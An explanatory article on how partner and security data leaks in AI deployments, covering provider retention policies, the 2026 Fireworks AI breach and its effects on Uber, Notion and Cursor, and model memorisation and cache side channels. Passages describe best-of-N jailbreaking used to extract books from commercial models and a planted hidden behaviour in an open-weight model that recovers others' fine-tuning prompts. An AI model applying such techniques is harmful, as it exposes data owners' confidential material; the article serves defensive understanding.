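# Leakage of partner data, including security data, in AI deployments

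## Who holds partner data in an AI deployment

Partner data is information that one organisation shares with another to build, run, test or use an AI system. It typically includes source code, access keys, activity logs and lists of unfixed software flaws. A company that wants an AI model to check its software has to let the model read that software, and the model usually runs on somebody else's computers. Copies therefore build up at the provider (the company that supplies the model or runs it for others), at the cloud company that rents out the machines, and at smaller firms that handle support or monitoring.

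The organisations that share data in this way are partners, and the owner is the partner the data belongs to. A holder is any organisation that has a copy of the owner's data or can access it, including a vendor that has a working password but has never logged in. A third party is anyone the owner has not authorised to have the data. A leak occurs when partner data reaches a third party, whether through theft, a mistake or the AI system's output.

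Commercial documents use some of these words differently. OpenAI, for example, publishes a list of "third party sub-processors", companies it uses to store or process customers' data. But a customer who accepts the data processing addendum gives OpenAI a general authorisation to use these companies, so they are holders. Data that passes to them has not leaked, even if nobody at the customer has read the list.

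### Leaks, permitted uses and misuse

An owner can object to how its data is used even when the data hasn't leaked. According to Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident*, of November 2026, the coding-tool company kept records of some customers' sessions in storage that it shared with a vendor. Cursor had permission to train models on those records, so the leak occurred only when an attacker copied them. The case is harder when a holder trains on data without permission. The holder has broken its agreement, but the data has reached nobody new, so it leaks only if the trained model later repeats it to a third party.

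Misuse means using the AI to do harm, and it need not involve partner data. *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, by Claude's developer Anthropic, gives state espionage and data extortion as examples. It also describes "best-of-N jailbreaking", in which a user sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping one will get past the safeguards. Such an attempt can't be detected from a single request, so Anthropic by default keeps 30 days of prompts and outputs from its most capable models and analyses them together. But each prompt that a provider stores to catch misuse is another copy that can leak.

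### Training, inference and agent traces

Training sets a model's weights, the numbers that determine its answers. Fine-tuning is a shorter round of training on a smaller set of examples, often from a single customer. Inference is the use of the finished model to answer prompts, which does not change the weights. Traces of training data can therefore remain in the model itself, while copies of a prompt sent at inference remain only in the systems around it. Microsoft describes the models it hosts as stateless, meaning they store no prompts or answers.

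A stateless model keeps nothing from earlier requests, so during a long task another system must store the history. This is either the customer's own program, which resends the full history with each request, or a storage service that the provider runs alongside the model. Some copies of partner data in an AI deployment exist only for this reason.

Providers usually run one system for many customers, called tenants. Tenants may share machines and databases, with labels in the software to keep their data apart. For example, Microsoft logically separates the prompts it stores for human review of suspected misuse, using an identifier for the customer's resource on each request.

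An application programming interface (API) lets one program use another. The program making a request sends an API key with it to show which customer the request comes from. The key is a string of characters, and anyone who has it can generally make requests in the customer's name. An API key is a type of secret, which is a password, key or token that grants access to a system.

An AI agent is a model that works in steps, using software that lets it open files, run commands and see the results. An agent trace is the stored record of what the agent read, wrote and did in a session. *Data Privacy*, from the monitoring software company Sentry, lists what such a record can contain: prompts, system instructions, the model's responses, and the arguments and results of tool calls. When a tool call opens a file, the result is the file's text.

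### The path of one request

A hypothetical bank has an AI model search its payment software for flaws. A developer starts a coding agent and tells it to examine the module that approves transfers. The agent opens the module and then a configuration file beside it that contains a database password, so the code and the password both go into the same prompt.

The bank holds the first copies. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, keeps session transcripts in plain text on the developer's machine for 30 days by default. Anyone who gets into that machine can read the password in the transcripts, even if the bank has since deleted the configuration file. Other companies may also receive copies. If the bank has built its own application and added Sentry's agent monitoring, Sentry also receives the prompts and tool results by default. A developer who reports a bug from inside Claude Code sends the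 full conversation, including code, to Anthropic, which keeps it for five years according to its *Data policies*. The same command also lets the developer open an issue in a public repository.

The bank's prompt goes either to the provider or to a cloud platform that runs the provider's model, and the route determines who holds the data. Even similar routes can differ: Anthropic handles the retained prompts with Claude Platform on AWS, Amazon's cloud, while AWS keeps them with Amazon Bedrock. The holder can also change over time, and a list of holders that the invented bank drew up in June 2026 would have been wrong by November. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reported that in June customers could use that model on Bedrock only with a setting that sent their prompts and outputs to Anthropic. By November, AWS's *Data retention* described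 the setting as a leftover with no such effect, and said that AWS keeps the prompts for up to 30 days, may review them itself, and does not pass them on.

The model server converts the prompt into large arrays of numbers. Caching these saves work when the next request begins with the same text, as an agent's requests usually do. OpenAI may store the arrays, encrypted, for up to 24 hours on the machine that ran the model. Its main interface for building agents saves the conversation for longer, storing responses for at least 30 days by default. Files that a customer uploads stay until the customer deletes them or they reach an expiry date the customer has set. If the bank has connected the model to an outside tool, whatever the model sends to that tool is subject to the tool operator's storage rules, not the provider's retention settings.

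Misuse monitoring produces a separate set of copies. OpenAI keeps misuse-monitoring logs, which may include prompts and responses, for up to 30 days by default. Cloud platforms may also store data differently depending on the model. For most OpenAI models, AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* provides for storing only traffic flagged by a classifier (an automatic filter), but for Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 it provides for storing all traffic. Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?* gives a standard period of 30 days for business customers who use its API, and up to two years for inputs and outputs that its classifiers flag as violating its usage policy. The invented bank should take the longer period seriously, because a request to find exploitable flaws in payment software can look much like the start of an attack.

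People may then read the content that the filter flags. OpenAI may share samples of it with subprocessors, the companies that a holder brings in to store or process the owner's data. Its subprocessor list names the outsourcing firms TaskUs and Accenture for moderation, and the places where they work include the Philippines. Support staff may also see data, though here the customer decides what to send. In the Cursor incident, the attacker obtained credentials that users had given to Cursor's support team.

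Evaluation jobs and training sets hold deliberate copies of partner data. An evaluation measures how well a model does on a fixed set of examples, and real sessions make good examples. Microsoft offers a feature that saves a customer's prompts and the model's answers so the customer can use them for evaluation or fine-tuning. Related jobs can send data to companies that the people who wrote it have never heard of. According to Notion's *Fireworks AI incident* (2026), the workspace company had sent chat transcripts to Fireworks, an AI infrastructure company, to classify them for a feature that showed customers how they used AI. These copies also tend to last. Most of the traces in Cursor's shared storage dated from 2025 and were still there when the attacker gained access in autumn 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic both require customers to opt in before training on their business data, so the invented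 bank can keep its code out of their training sets by not opting in.

The AI provider may not be the only holder of partner data, because it also uses subprocessors. OpenAI's June 2026 list names 19 outside companies, six of which supply cloud infrastructure. Few of them would receive any one request. The support firms receive only what a customer shares in a support case, and three of the companies are not involved for API customers with zero data retention, which means the provider does not store prompts and outputs after answering.

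### How security data differs from personal data

Much of what the invented bank sends is security data, meaning data that helps an attacker, such as unpatched vulnerabilities, access keys, network layouts, source code and incident records. Data protection law and the contracts that follow it deal with personal data, which is information about identifiable people. In the February 2024 version of its data processing addendum, OpenAI (2024) defined "Customer Data" as personal data that the customer provides. A payment module or a list of flaws would fall outside that definition unless it named someone. Confidentiality clauses elsewhere in the contract may protect such data, but the bank has to check. The subprocessor list uses the addendum's definition of customer data, so whether the list covers source code also depends on the wording in force.

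For personal data, the number of people affected is a reasonable first measure of the damage. *Uber driver licence data stolen via Fireworks AI* (Stan, 2026) reports a case that affected nearly 7,900 people, according to state filings. Such counts are a poor measure for security data because one stolen item can give access to other systems. Fewer than 0.01% of Cursor's customers had API credentials in the stolen traces, yet starting with credentials in those traces, the attacker reached other software the company used, including archived source code and customer emails.

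Security data also goes out of date, and its owner can make that happen. A bank can revoke a key, and a flaw is useless against a patched machine. Drivers cannot cancel a name or a date of birth in the same way. However, revoking a key does not undo what an attacker did while it worked, and source code stays informative for as long as the software is in use.

The owner may have very little time to respond. Wharton's *Two Early 2026 AI Exposures* (2026) describes a test in which an autonomous AI agent from CodeWall, starting without any credentials, attacked the internal AI platform of the consulting firm McKinsey. In less than two hours it had access to 46.5 million chat messages in plain text and 728,000 confidential files. The test shows how fast an attacker can reach data, but it is weaker evidence of how soon a criminal would use a stolen key. Still, a rule that deletes logs after 30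 days offers little protection against an attacker who needs only two hours.

### The invented bank's inventory

Wharton advises organisations to map each AI system's data flows, prompt storage, logging and outside dependencies. Suppose the invented bank uses one of the restricted models in Anthropic's *Covered Models*. Only approved partners can use these models, and the provider keeps prompts and outputs for at least 30 days. The developers run the agent on the bank's own machines. A monitoring vendor receives the traces, and an outside supplier wrote part of the payment software and must repair it. The search has found 40 flaws, all still unpatched.

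| Data item (invented bank) | Holders | How long copies last | What ends the danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source code | The bank; the supplier, for its part; the provider, in prompts; the monitoring vendor, in traces | At the bank and supplier, as long as the software is in use; at the provider, at least 30 days, and up to 2 years if flagged; at the vendor, as its contract provides | Nothing ends it completely while the software runs; fixing flaws and removing keys from the code reduce it |
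| 40 unpatched flaws | The bank; the supplier, for flaws in its part; the provider, in the model's answers; the monitoring vendor | In the bank's and supplier's repair records, until someone deletes them; elsewhere as for source code | A patch on every machine that runs the software, flaw by flaw |
| Access keys | The bank; every holder of a prompt, trace or support message that contains one | As long as the longest-lived copy, which may be a bug report that the provider keeps for 5 years | Revoking and replacing the key, then checking what it opened |
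| Agent traces | The bank, on developers' machines; the provider; the monitoring vendor; anyone who runs evaluation or training jobs on them | On developers' machines, 30 days by default; at the provider and vendor, as for source code; in evaluation and training sets, until someone deletes them | Replacing every key and patching every flaw in the trace; any source code in it stays sensitive |

The agent traces are the easiest item to overlook because nobody at the bank created them on purpose. A single trace can contain the other three items.

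For the 40 flaws, the last two columns together determine how long a copy is dangerous. A copy is dangerous only while it exists and the flaw is unpatched, so the risk lasts for the shorter of the two periods. If the invented bank patches a flaw in 20 days, the provider's 30-day copy is dangerous for 20 days. If patching takes 90 days, the copy is dangerous for 30, provided that no filter has flagged it and the provider deletes it on time. Once a third party has taken its own copy, the provider's deletion no longer ends the risk, and the bank can rely only on the patch.

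## Leaks through vendors, shared storage and access keys

An attacker can get a company's data by breaking into one of its vendors. A vendor that works on the data has a copy of it or a key to where the company stores it, and a vendor with thousands of customers has many of both. In October 2026, criminals broke into Fireworks AI, which runs AI models for other businesses. Data belonging to at least three of its customers leaked: Uber, Notion and Cursor.

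### The two break-ins at Fireworks

Fireworks specialises in open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Customers pay it for the machines and software to run, fine-tune and evaluate these models. The company started in 2022 and has more than 10,000 customers, according to *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026).

On 6 October Fireworks found that somebody was using its internal credentials without permission. According to the company's first bulletin, summarised in *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026), the intruder had used them to read environment variables from evaluation jobs in a limited number of customer accounts. An environment variable is a named value that a program receives when it starts. Developers often pass secrets this way to keep them out of the program's code. An evaluation job might need a secret to fetch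 test examples from the customer's storage, or to send answers to another company's model for marking. Encrypting the secret on disk doesn't protect it while the job is using it, because the job needs it in readable form. Anyone who could read the variables therefore got the API keys and tokens that customers had stored there, which can give access to systems outside Fireworks.

In its first bulletin, Fireworks reported no evidence that the intruder had reached customers' models, datasets, training data or inference traffic. It had to revise that statement a month later.

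The second Fireworks break-in began on 23 October, when criminals attacked a cloud provider that hosted research and development machines for Fireworks. The next day the intruder reached those machines through the provider and ran an unauthorised program on them, which exposed more customer data. Development machines often have weaker protection than the systems that serve customers.

Fireworks published its revised account on 9 November, after bringing in Unit 42, the incident-response team of the security company Palo Alto Networks. According to 杨 (2026), in *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报*, the intruder reached descriptive information about customers' resources, such as their names and creation dates, and account records with addresses, invoices, balances and usage. For a small number of customers, the intruder also reached secrets, parts of datasets and the weights of unfinished models.

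Fireworks didn't store payment card numbers, so nobody could have stolen them from it. It had found no evidence that anyone stole prompts, outputs or other inference traffic, but its investigation was still running and had not ruled out theft. The company had seen no successful intrusion into its customer-facing systems after 25 October.

Fireworks linked the attack to a criminal group that sells stolen access to large language models, a trade known as LLMjacking. The thief takes a customer's key or token, resells use of the model cheaply, and leaves the customer with the bill. Greig reports that Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, found fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in a single day, and of up to $1 million at some organisations before anyone revoked the access. Such a group can make money from an API key whatever data it gives access to, so a company can be a target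 even if nobody would want its data.

### Uber's driving licences

Uber created a cloud storage area for its provider to work in, according to CyberSec24's *Uber Breach Exposes 149,346 Driver’s License Records* (2026). The area held images of driving licences and the names, home addresses, dates of birth and licence numbers taken from them.

*Uber : les données sensibles de près de 150 000 personnes exposées* (Lazzaroni, 2026) gives the dates from Uber's filings with American state authorities. Somebody used Fireworks' stolen credentials to access the data on 7 October, a day after Fireworks had found the misuse and begun to contain it. At least one route to a customer's data therefore still worked a day into the response. Fireworks told Uber on 9 October, and Uber immediately cut the connections between the two companies. By 13 October, Uber's investigation had found that the intruder had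 reached personal data. Letters to the people affected began to go out on 10 November, 34 days after the theft.

In the Uber leak, hackers stole information on 149,346 driver's licenses, all in the United States. Slashdot's *Uber Says Hackers Stole Info On Nearly 150K Driver's Licenses* (2026), which quotes the news site TechCrunch, takes the figure from a notice filed in Oregon, and Lazzaroni found the same total in a Texas filing. Stan's count of nearly 7,900 evidently covered only some of the states. Early totals for such leaks can be far off because each state's filing may list only its own residents.

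Claims Journal's *Uber Says US Drivers’ License Data Stolen in Data Breach* (2026) notes that Uber's notice on the California attorney general's website does not name the provider. TechCrunch identified it as Fireworks, and the dates fit. Uber told the people affected that it had found no misuse of the data so far. This is only limited reassurance, because someone who discovers a fraudulent loan in their name has little chance of tracing it to a particular theft.

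Uber's use of separate storage limited the breach, because the credentials opened no other Uber system and the intruder could not go further from there. However, it did not protect the drivers whose licences were stored there, and Uber's alerts were not triggered because the credentials were valid.

Fireworks' first bulletin is dated 9 October, the same day it warned Uber. A vendor can accurately say that customers' datasets on its platform appear untouched while someone is using the vendor's credentials to open a customer's own storage. A data owner who receives such a statement should also ask which keys to its own systems the vendor held and whether all of them have stopped working.

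### Notion's chat transcripts

Notion used Fireworks to run open-weight models inside its product and to classify chats for Insights, its usage-reporting feature. Notion learned of its leak in stages and has published the dates.

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 November | Fireworks tells Notion in the evening that intruders have accessed a small set of data. Notion finds only synthetic test data in it, and nothing from customers |
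| 3 November | By morning Notion has disconnected its systems from Fireworks |
| 4 November | Notion deletes all its data in the Fireworks system |
| 6 November | Fireworks tells Notion that the intruders may have accessed customer data after all. Notion starts a second investigation |
| 8 November | Fireworks confirms the final set of affected data. Notion finds chat transcripts from the Insights feature in it |
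| 9 November | Notion contacts the affected customers |

Notion acted quickly and treated the first warning as serious, even though it seemed to involve only made-up data. But the theft had already happened when Notion took its steps on 3 and 4 November. The deletion on 4 November also left at least one copy, since Fireworks handed over the affected dataset four days later. That copy may well have been useful, because without it Notion could not have worked out whose chats had been stolen.

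The leak affected fewer than 1% of Notion's workspaces, the shared areas where a customer's staff keep their documents. The great majority of the transcripts had no label showing who wrote them or which workspace they came from. The transcripts also left out the results of tool calls, which can include whole documents. Notion could still return the transcripts to the right customers, presumably by matching them with its own records, which the thieves did not have.

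Text that people typed remains in the data after labels are removed. For example, a user who asks an AI assistant to tidy up a contract has probably pasted in the names of both parties. Notion advised affected customers to treat the data as exposed and to replace any password or key pasted into a chat.

If the contract was as Notion describes it, Fireworks should not have kept the transcripts. According to a Notion help page quoted in KIberblick's *Notion-AI-Chats beim Fireworks-Angriff erbeutet* (2026), Fireworks had promised not to retain Notion's data, but Notion found during its investigation that the Fireworks endpoints it used (the addresses to which its programs sent requests) had retained it. Fireworks maintains that zero data retention is the default for its inference service and that it has no evidence of stolen prompts or outputs.

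Both accounts could be accurate. After the break-ins, Fireworks suspended customers' own uploads and downloads of datasets for batch inference, in which a customer submits many requests together. If Notion's classification jobs ran this way, Notion may have thought of the transcripts as inference traffic while Fireworks' systems stored them as a dataset. This is only a possible explanation, but it shows why a customer needs to know which services a vendor's promise of zero retention covers.

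### Cursor's traces and the tampered extension

The attack on Cursor went furthest. By Cursor's account, it ran as follows.

1. Cursor had issued Fireworks an access key to a storage bucket, a container for files at a cloud company, which the two used for sharing data. The key allowed its user to read the files but not to change them.
2. An attacker obtained the key, which Fireworks had exposed, and copied agent traces from the bucket.
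3. A small number of the traces contained credentials that nobody had removed.
4. Starting with those credentials, the attacker got into several online tools that Cursor's staff used. Besides archived source code, support emails and credentials from support requests, these tools contained product usage figures and summaries of some customers' sessions with the coding agent.
5. With another credential, stolen from Cursor's internal data, the attacker placed a tampered program in the store from which Cursor's users download extensions.

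The first key was read-only, but the bucket it opened contained keys to other places, and the attacker eventually wrote files to a system that served Cursor's users. A read-only key limits what its user can do inside the bucket, but not what they can do with the contents.

The bucket held no sessions from customers who had switched on Cursor's Privacy Mode, and fewer than 0.05% of the remaining users had traces in the stolen set. Cursor presumably did not know that this small collection of old files, kept for offline analysis, contained a way into its own tools.

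The tampered program was a copy of the extension that connects Claude Code to a code editor. Cursor's store takes its extensions from a public catalogue called Open VSX and caches copies to deliver them faster. The attacker altered only the cached copies, so a developer who checked the extension in the public catalogue would have found the genuine version there while downloading the malicious one from Cursor. Anthropic was not involved, and the attacker did not exploit any flaw in its product.

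According to Cursor's *Security notice*, published on the day of the attack, the program collected details of the machine, such as its user name, its public internet address and the email address set in the developer's version-control software. It then tried to open a back door using SSH, a standard way of logging in to a computer remotely. It added the attacker's key to the machine's list of accepted keys, tried to switch on the machine's login service, and opened an outgoing connection to the attacker's server. The attacker could then have logged in through that connection, bypassing any firewall that blocked only incoming traffic. If the connection failed, the program tried again about once a minute.

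The back door did not work on most machines, because switching on the login service requires administrator rights that the extension lacked. The rest of the program still ran, and uninstalling the extension did not remove that code.

The malicious copy was available for about 11 hours on 29 October, from about 2:27 am to 1:35 pm Pacific time. Based on requests for particular cached versions, at most 5,000 users received it, and the number of machines the attacker could have entered must be much smaller. The victims would have been developers, whose machines tend to hold source code and keys. If a developer at the invented bank had installed the extension and the back door had worked, the attacker could have read the database password in the Claude Code transcripts.

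Privacy Mode kept a customer's prompts and code out of the shared bucket, but it gave no protection at this stage because anyone who downloaded the extension during those hours could receive the malicious copy. The leak of some customers' data therefore exposed other customers to attack, including people who had never agreed to share anything with Fireworks.

Several things limited the damage. Cursor keeps the code it ships in a separate system, which the attacker never reached, so the Cursor application and its official updates remained genuine. No keys for signing releases leaked either. Cursor's monitoring detected the unauthorised activity, and the company then deactivated the vendor's key and began to revoke credentials. Cursor last saw activity from the attacker on 1 November, and its defences blocked it.

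### What remains unknown

Fireworks has not explained how it lost the first internal credentials. An employee might have entered them on a fake login page, malware might have copied them from a laptop, or they might have come from an earlier breach at another company. Each would require a different fix, so a customer deciding whether to go back to Fireworks needs to know which one happened.

It is also unclear whether a single intrusion caused the losses at all three customers. David notes that none of the public statements confirm this, although each incident points back to Fireworks. The theft from Uber happened on 7 October, before the attack through the cloud provider, so it must belong to the first break-in or to something earlier. Notion heard nothing until 2 November, and Greig's report lists datasets among the material that the intruders reached in the second break-in, which suggests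 but does not prove that they took Notion's transcripts then. Cursor has not published the date when its traces were copied, so its key could have been among the secrets exposed in early October or have leaked weeks later.

The difference matters for Cursor. If the attacker took the key from an evaluation job in early October, replacing every secret stored at Fireworks on 9 October could have stopped the attack before it reached Cursor's internal tools, unless the attacker had already copied the traces. If the key leaked on 24 October, replacing it on the 9th would have helped only if Cursor had also put the new key out of the intruder's reach, because an intruder who still has access to the vendor's systems can steal the replacement too.

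It is also uncertain whether the same people carried out every step. Reselling access to models is a good motive for stealing keys from Fireworks, but a back door on developers' machines has more uses. Google researchers quoted by Greig say that some groups in this trade specialise in breaking in, then hand over to others who make money from the access. So whoever stole Cursor's key may have sold it.

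The first notices were all incomplete. Fireworks at first found only exposed secrets, and later found exposed datasets and model weights. Notion at first found only test data. Cursor's notice of 29 October listed one malicious version of the extension, 2.1.313, and its later account added a second, 2.1.312. Investigators start with the traces they notice first and need time to find the others, so these gaps are no reason to suspect concealment. But an owner who replaces only the keys named in the first notice will probably replace too few.

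### Similar breaches at other vendors

Arghire (2026), in *AI-Linked Breaches Mount as WorkOS, Northflank, Trigger.dev Disclose Hacks*, reported that three more suppliers of developers' tools disclosed break-ins around the time of the Fireworks attack. The article also described thefts of AI access tokens for resale. The method is older than that trade, and a 2025 case illustrates it.

In August 2025 attackers stole access tokens belonging to Drift, a website chat tool from the software company Salesloft. Drift's customers had connected it to their accounts at Salesforce, which stores companies' sales and support records, and the tokens let Drift read those records without a password. The attackers used them to export data from hundreds of organisations over about ten days. Google's threat researchers found that the attackers then searched the exported records for passwords, AWS keys and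 tokens for the data-storage company Snowflake. Support records can contain such credentials because some customers include login details when they report a problem.

In May 2026, an attacker broke into an AWS account belonging to Braintrust, whose software records and evaluates the behaviour of AI applications. The company discovered the break-in on 4 May, after a report of suspicious behaviour, and emailed its customers the next day. *Braintrust security incident raises concerns over AI supply chain risks* (Paganini, 2026) quotes the company's notice, which describes the incident as contained. According to SecurityWeek, the account probably gave the attacker access to the keys that Braintrust's customers use to call AI models. At least one customer was affected, and three reported spikes in usage, which occur when someone resells a stolen key.

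Braintrust asked all its customers to replace their organisation-level keys, which work for a whole company rather than a single project. Customers could do this without waiting to learn whether the attacker had copied their key. Replacing a key is inconvenient, especially if several programs use it, but much less harmful than leaving a stolen key active.

Vercel, a web-hosting company, disclosed a breach in April 2026 that had started at Context.ai, the maker of an AI tool that a Vercel employee had connected to their Google work account. The attacker used that connection to take over the account, then got into some of Vercel's systems and could read environment variables that customers had not marked as sensitive. The attack did not require Context.ai to hold a copy of Vercel's data.

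Attackers can also go through software that companies install on their own machines. CX Today's *Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Companies in Largest AI Infrastructure Breach* (2026) covers an attack on LiteLLM, an open-source program that passes requests to many AI models and therefore often handles the keys for all of them. Mercor, which recruits specialists to produce training data for AI developers, was among the companies that reported a related breach. A list of vendors might not have included LiteLLM, because running it requires no contract or account. An inventory of holders therefore has to cover the software that handles keys as well as the companies that receive data.

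In November 2025 OpenAI disclosed that an attacker had stolen data from Mixpanel, a former analytics supplier that had measured how people used the website for OpenAI's API. According to OpenAI's *mixpanel incident*, no chats, API requests, passwords, credentials or API keys were lost. Thieves could use the stolen contact details to write convincing fake emails, but the data gave them no direct access to other systems because OpenAI had never given Mixpanel anything that would.

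### How one key leads to another

Three conditions recur in these incidents, though only some cases meet all three. First, a vendor has a copy of the owner's data, or access to it, with the owner's permission. Second, a key or token still works after it is stolen. Third, the data that key or token unlocks includes more secrets, which give access to another system.

| Incident | What the vendor or tool had | What the attacker could open next |
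|---|---|---|
| Uber, October 2026 | Credentials for storage with drivers' licence data | No other Uber system |
| Notion, autumn 2026 | Chat transcripts | Whatever a password or key pasted into a chat would open |
| Cursor, autumn 2026 | A read-only key to a bucket of agent traces | Internal tools, then the cache for extensions |
| Braintrust, May 2026 | Customers' keys to AI models | The customers' accounts with AI providers |
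| Vercel, April 2026 | A connection to an employee's work account | Internal systems and some customers' environment variables |
| Salesloft Drift, August 2025 | Tokens for customers' Salesforce records | Systems whose passwords or keys appeared in the records |
| Mixpanel, November 2025 | Website analytics | Nothing directly |

Cursor and Salesloft Drift fit the description best. Uber meets the first two conditions, and Mixpanel meets only the first. The comparison does not show how common each type of breach is, because companies disclose the serious cases and nobody knows how many stolen keys led to no further breach. It does support judging a breach by the secrets in the stolen material rather than by the number of people affected. The data stolen from Uber covered 149,346 people but did not give the thieves access to anything else.

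The second condition needs care because none of the companies has published how long its keys were meant to last. Cursor's keys must have worked long enough for the attacker to copy the bucket, and the provider's credentials still gave access to Uber's data a day after Fireworks found the first signs of misuse. A key that expires after an hour would give a thief less time, but an hour may be enough to copy a small bucket, and a thief who is still inside the vendor's systems can take the next key when the vendor receives it.

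The third condition is easy to underestimate when secrets are rare. Suppose that the invented bank's coding agent produces 2,000 traces a month, and that the monitoring vendor keeps them all for a year. The bank runs a filter that removes passwords and keys before the traces leave, and it misses a working secret in only one trace out of 10,000. If such misses occur independently, the chance that a set of *n* traces contains at least one working secret is

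1 − (1 − 1/10,000)ⁿ

If the vendor keeps the full year's 24,000 traces, the chance that it holds a key to at least one of the bank's systems is about 91%, even with a filter that is right 99.99% of the time. If it keeps only a single month's 2,000 traces, the chance is about 18%, so most of the risk comes from keeping old traces.

Real secrets do not turn up independently. If a developer's configuration file contains a password, the agent may read that file in every session, and the same password will appear in dozens of traces while hundreds of others contain none. For a given average rate, this clustering makes a set of traces less likely to contain any secret. Some older secrets will also have stopped working before a thief finds them. The bank's true figure could therefore be well below 91%, though the bank can't know by how much until it searches the traces.

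The invented bank's traces would be dangerous even if the filter removed every password and key, because they would still describe 40 unpatched flaws in the bank's payment software. A thief who can reach that software and reads how to exploit one of the flaws may not need a password.

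## Leaks through model training and shared servers

Partner data can leak without anyone stealing a key. A model trained on the data may repeat it in an answer to another customer. A shared server may also respond faster to one customer because another has just sent the same text, and the faster response reveals something about that text. A trained model can repeat data for as long as the model is in use, whereas text cached on a server usually disappears within a day.

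### How a model repeats its training data

A model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. In training, it predicts each next token, and a program adjusts its weights to make the correct token more likely. From most text, the model learns general patterns. A random password follows no pattern, so the model can only get better at predicting it by storing it in the weights. Researchers call this memorisation. Extraction means getting the model to output the stored text.

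*Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini et al., 2022) measured what makes models more likely to repeat their training data. The researchers gave models the beginning of a passage from that data and counted how often the models continued it word for word. This happened more often with larger models, passages that appeared more times in the training data, and longer beginnings. Each relationship was roughly logarithmic, so going from 10 copies to 100 added about as much as going from 1 to 10. A model with 6 billion weights had memorised at least 1% of its training data.

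Small training sets raise the risk further. For *How much do language models memorize?* (2025), Morris and colleagues trained hundreds of small models from scratch and estimated that a model can memorise about 3.6 bits per weight. Once the training data exceeded that capacity, the models memorised less of each example and relied more on general patterns. At that rate, a model with 8 billion weights could memorise about 3.6 GB, far more than most fine-tuning sets contain. The estimate is only a rough guide to fine-tuning, because the weights already store a great deal when fine-tuning starts.

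Suppose a bank fine-tunes a model on 500 agent traces, and 40 of them contain the same database password. If training goes through the set three times, the password appears 120 times during training. The bank could lower the risk of a leak by removing repeated passages, or by training with differential privacy, which limits how much any one example can change the model.

Extraction also works on deployed models that have safeguards against it. Ahmed and colleagues gave four commercial models the opening of a well-known book and repeatedly asked them to continue (*Extracting books from production language models*, 2026). Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 produced about 77% and 70% of the first Harry Potter novel nearly word for word, without jailbreaking. Claude 3.7 Sonnet required best-of-N jailbreaking, but then produced about 96% of one book. GPT-4.1 needed many more attempts and stopped after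 about 4%.

A famous novel is close to the worst case for extraction because training data collected from the web may contain many copies of it, and the researchers could check the output against the book. A payment module that appeared in the training data only once would be much harder to extract. A thief would also have trouble telling real code from code the model had made up, but could check a password by trying it.

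The company that supplies a model can sometimes extract the data another company uses to fine-tune it. In *Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs* (2025), Zhang and colleagues gave an open-weight model a hidden behaviour before another party fine-tuned it, then recovered fine-tuning prompts just by sending requests to the finished model. Out of 5,000 prompts, they recovered 76.3% exactly under realistic conditions and 94.9% under ideal ones. A company that fine-tunes on security data therefore needs to know who published the original model, even if it does all the training on its own machines.

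### What a promise not to train covers

If partner data never enters training, nobody can extract it from the weights. A promise not to train on the data is therefore valuable, but it binds only the company that makes it and covers only the accounts and uses it specifies. For example, OpenAI and Anthropic train on business data only if the customer opts in, but that rule doesn't restrict a monitoring vendor that receives the same text.

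If a developer at the invented bank signed in to Claude Code with a personal plan, the bank's business terms would not cover that session. In August 2025 Anthropic began asking people on its personal plans whether it could train on their chats and coding sessions.

Product settings can also allow partner data to be used for training. In 2025 OpenAI offered some API customers free daily tokens if they switched on a setting that shared their traffic for training. Cursor's Privacy Mode controlled whether the company could train on a customer's traces. Such a setting may apply to a whole organisation, so the person who changes it may not know what the prompts contain.

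Feedback such as a thumbs-down often includes more than the user intends, because the developer needs the conversation to find out what went wrong. Claude Code's bug reports, for example, include it. The customer has to check whether the provider may train on feedback, since the terms may differ from those for ordinary prompts.

Evaluation is harder to classify. It does not change a model's weights, but the same examples can later serve as training data. A developer might also choose between two versions of a model by comparing their scores on a customer's sessions. This uses the customer's data to improve a product, though many people would not call it training. The invented bank should ask for a promise that explicitly covers evaluation and feedback.

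### How servers share the key-value cache

Data that is not used for training still passes through the provider's servers. A server builds and reuses a key-value cache (KV cache), which is the arrays of numbers it computes from a prompt.

1. The server splits the prompt into tokens.
2. For each token, the model computes keys and values. The keys help it work out which earlier tokens matter for the next one, and the values carry the information it takes from them.
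3. The server keeps these numbers in memory, usually on the graphics processor (GPU) that runs the model. It then doesn't have to compute them again for every token of the answer.
4. When a later prompt begins with exactly the same tokens, the server reuses the stored numbers up to the first difference and computes only the rest.

A server can reuse a token's keys and values for another prompt because they depend only on that token and the ones before it. If two prompts differ in their first token, the server can't reuse any keys or values between them.

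The cache takes up a lot of memory. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *I Know What You Asked*, put it at roughly 1 MB per token, though some newer models need less. At that rate, a 20,000-token prompt would fill a quarter of the 80 GB GPU they used. If 50 tenants' prompts begin with the same long instructions, keeping one shared copy of the cache for those instructions saves memory and computing time.

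Users can also detect when a server has reused cached work, because the answer starts sooner. In *The Illusion of Local Privacy*, Ibrahim, Ikram and Salama (2026) measured the time to the first token on their own servers, using the 9-billion-parameter model Qwen3.5. It was 47 milliseconds when the beginning of the prompt was in the cache and 1,150 milliseconds when it was not. If tenants share a cache, a customer who sends a guessed prompt and gets a fast response learns that somebody recently sent a prompt with the same beginning.

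This only confirms or rules out a guess, but that is enough when there are few possibilities, as with a standard form whose only blank is an age. Longer secrets are safer unless the server reveals matches one token at a time. If a secret has *n* tokens and each could be any of *V* tokens, an attacker who has to guess the whole secret at once may need up to *V*ⁿ guesses, while one who can confirm each token separately needs at most *n* × *V*. If *V* is 100,000 and *n* is 5, the maximum falls from 10²⁵ guesses to 500,000.

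### What attackers have recovered through a shared cache

Wu and colleagues showed that token-by-token recovery can work on a server they ran themselves. The server ran SGLang, an open-source program for serving models, which gave priority to requests that matched more of the cached text. A correct guess therefore got an answer before wrong ones, so the researchers could use the order of the answers instead of measuring response times. They used another language model to propose likely next tokens, which greatly reduced the number of guesses.

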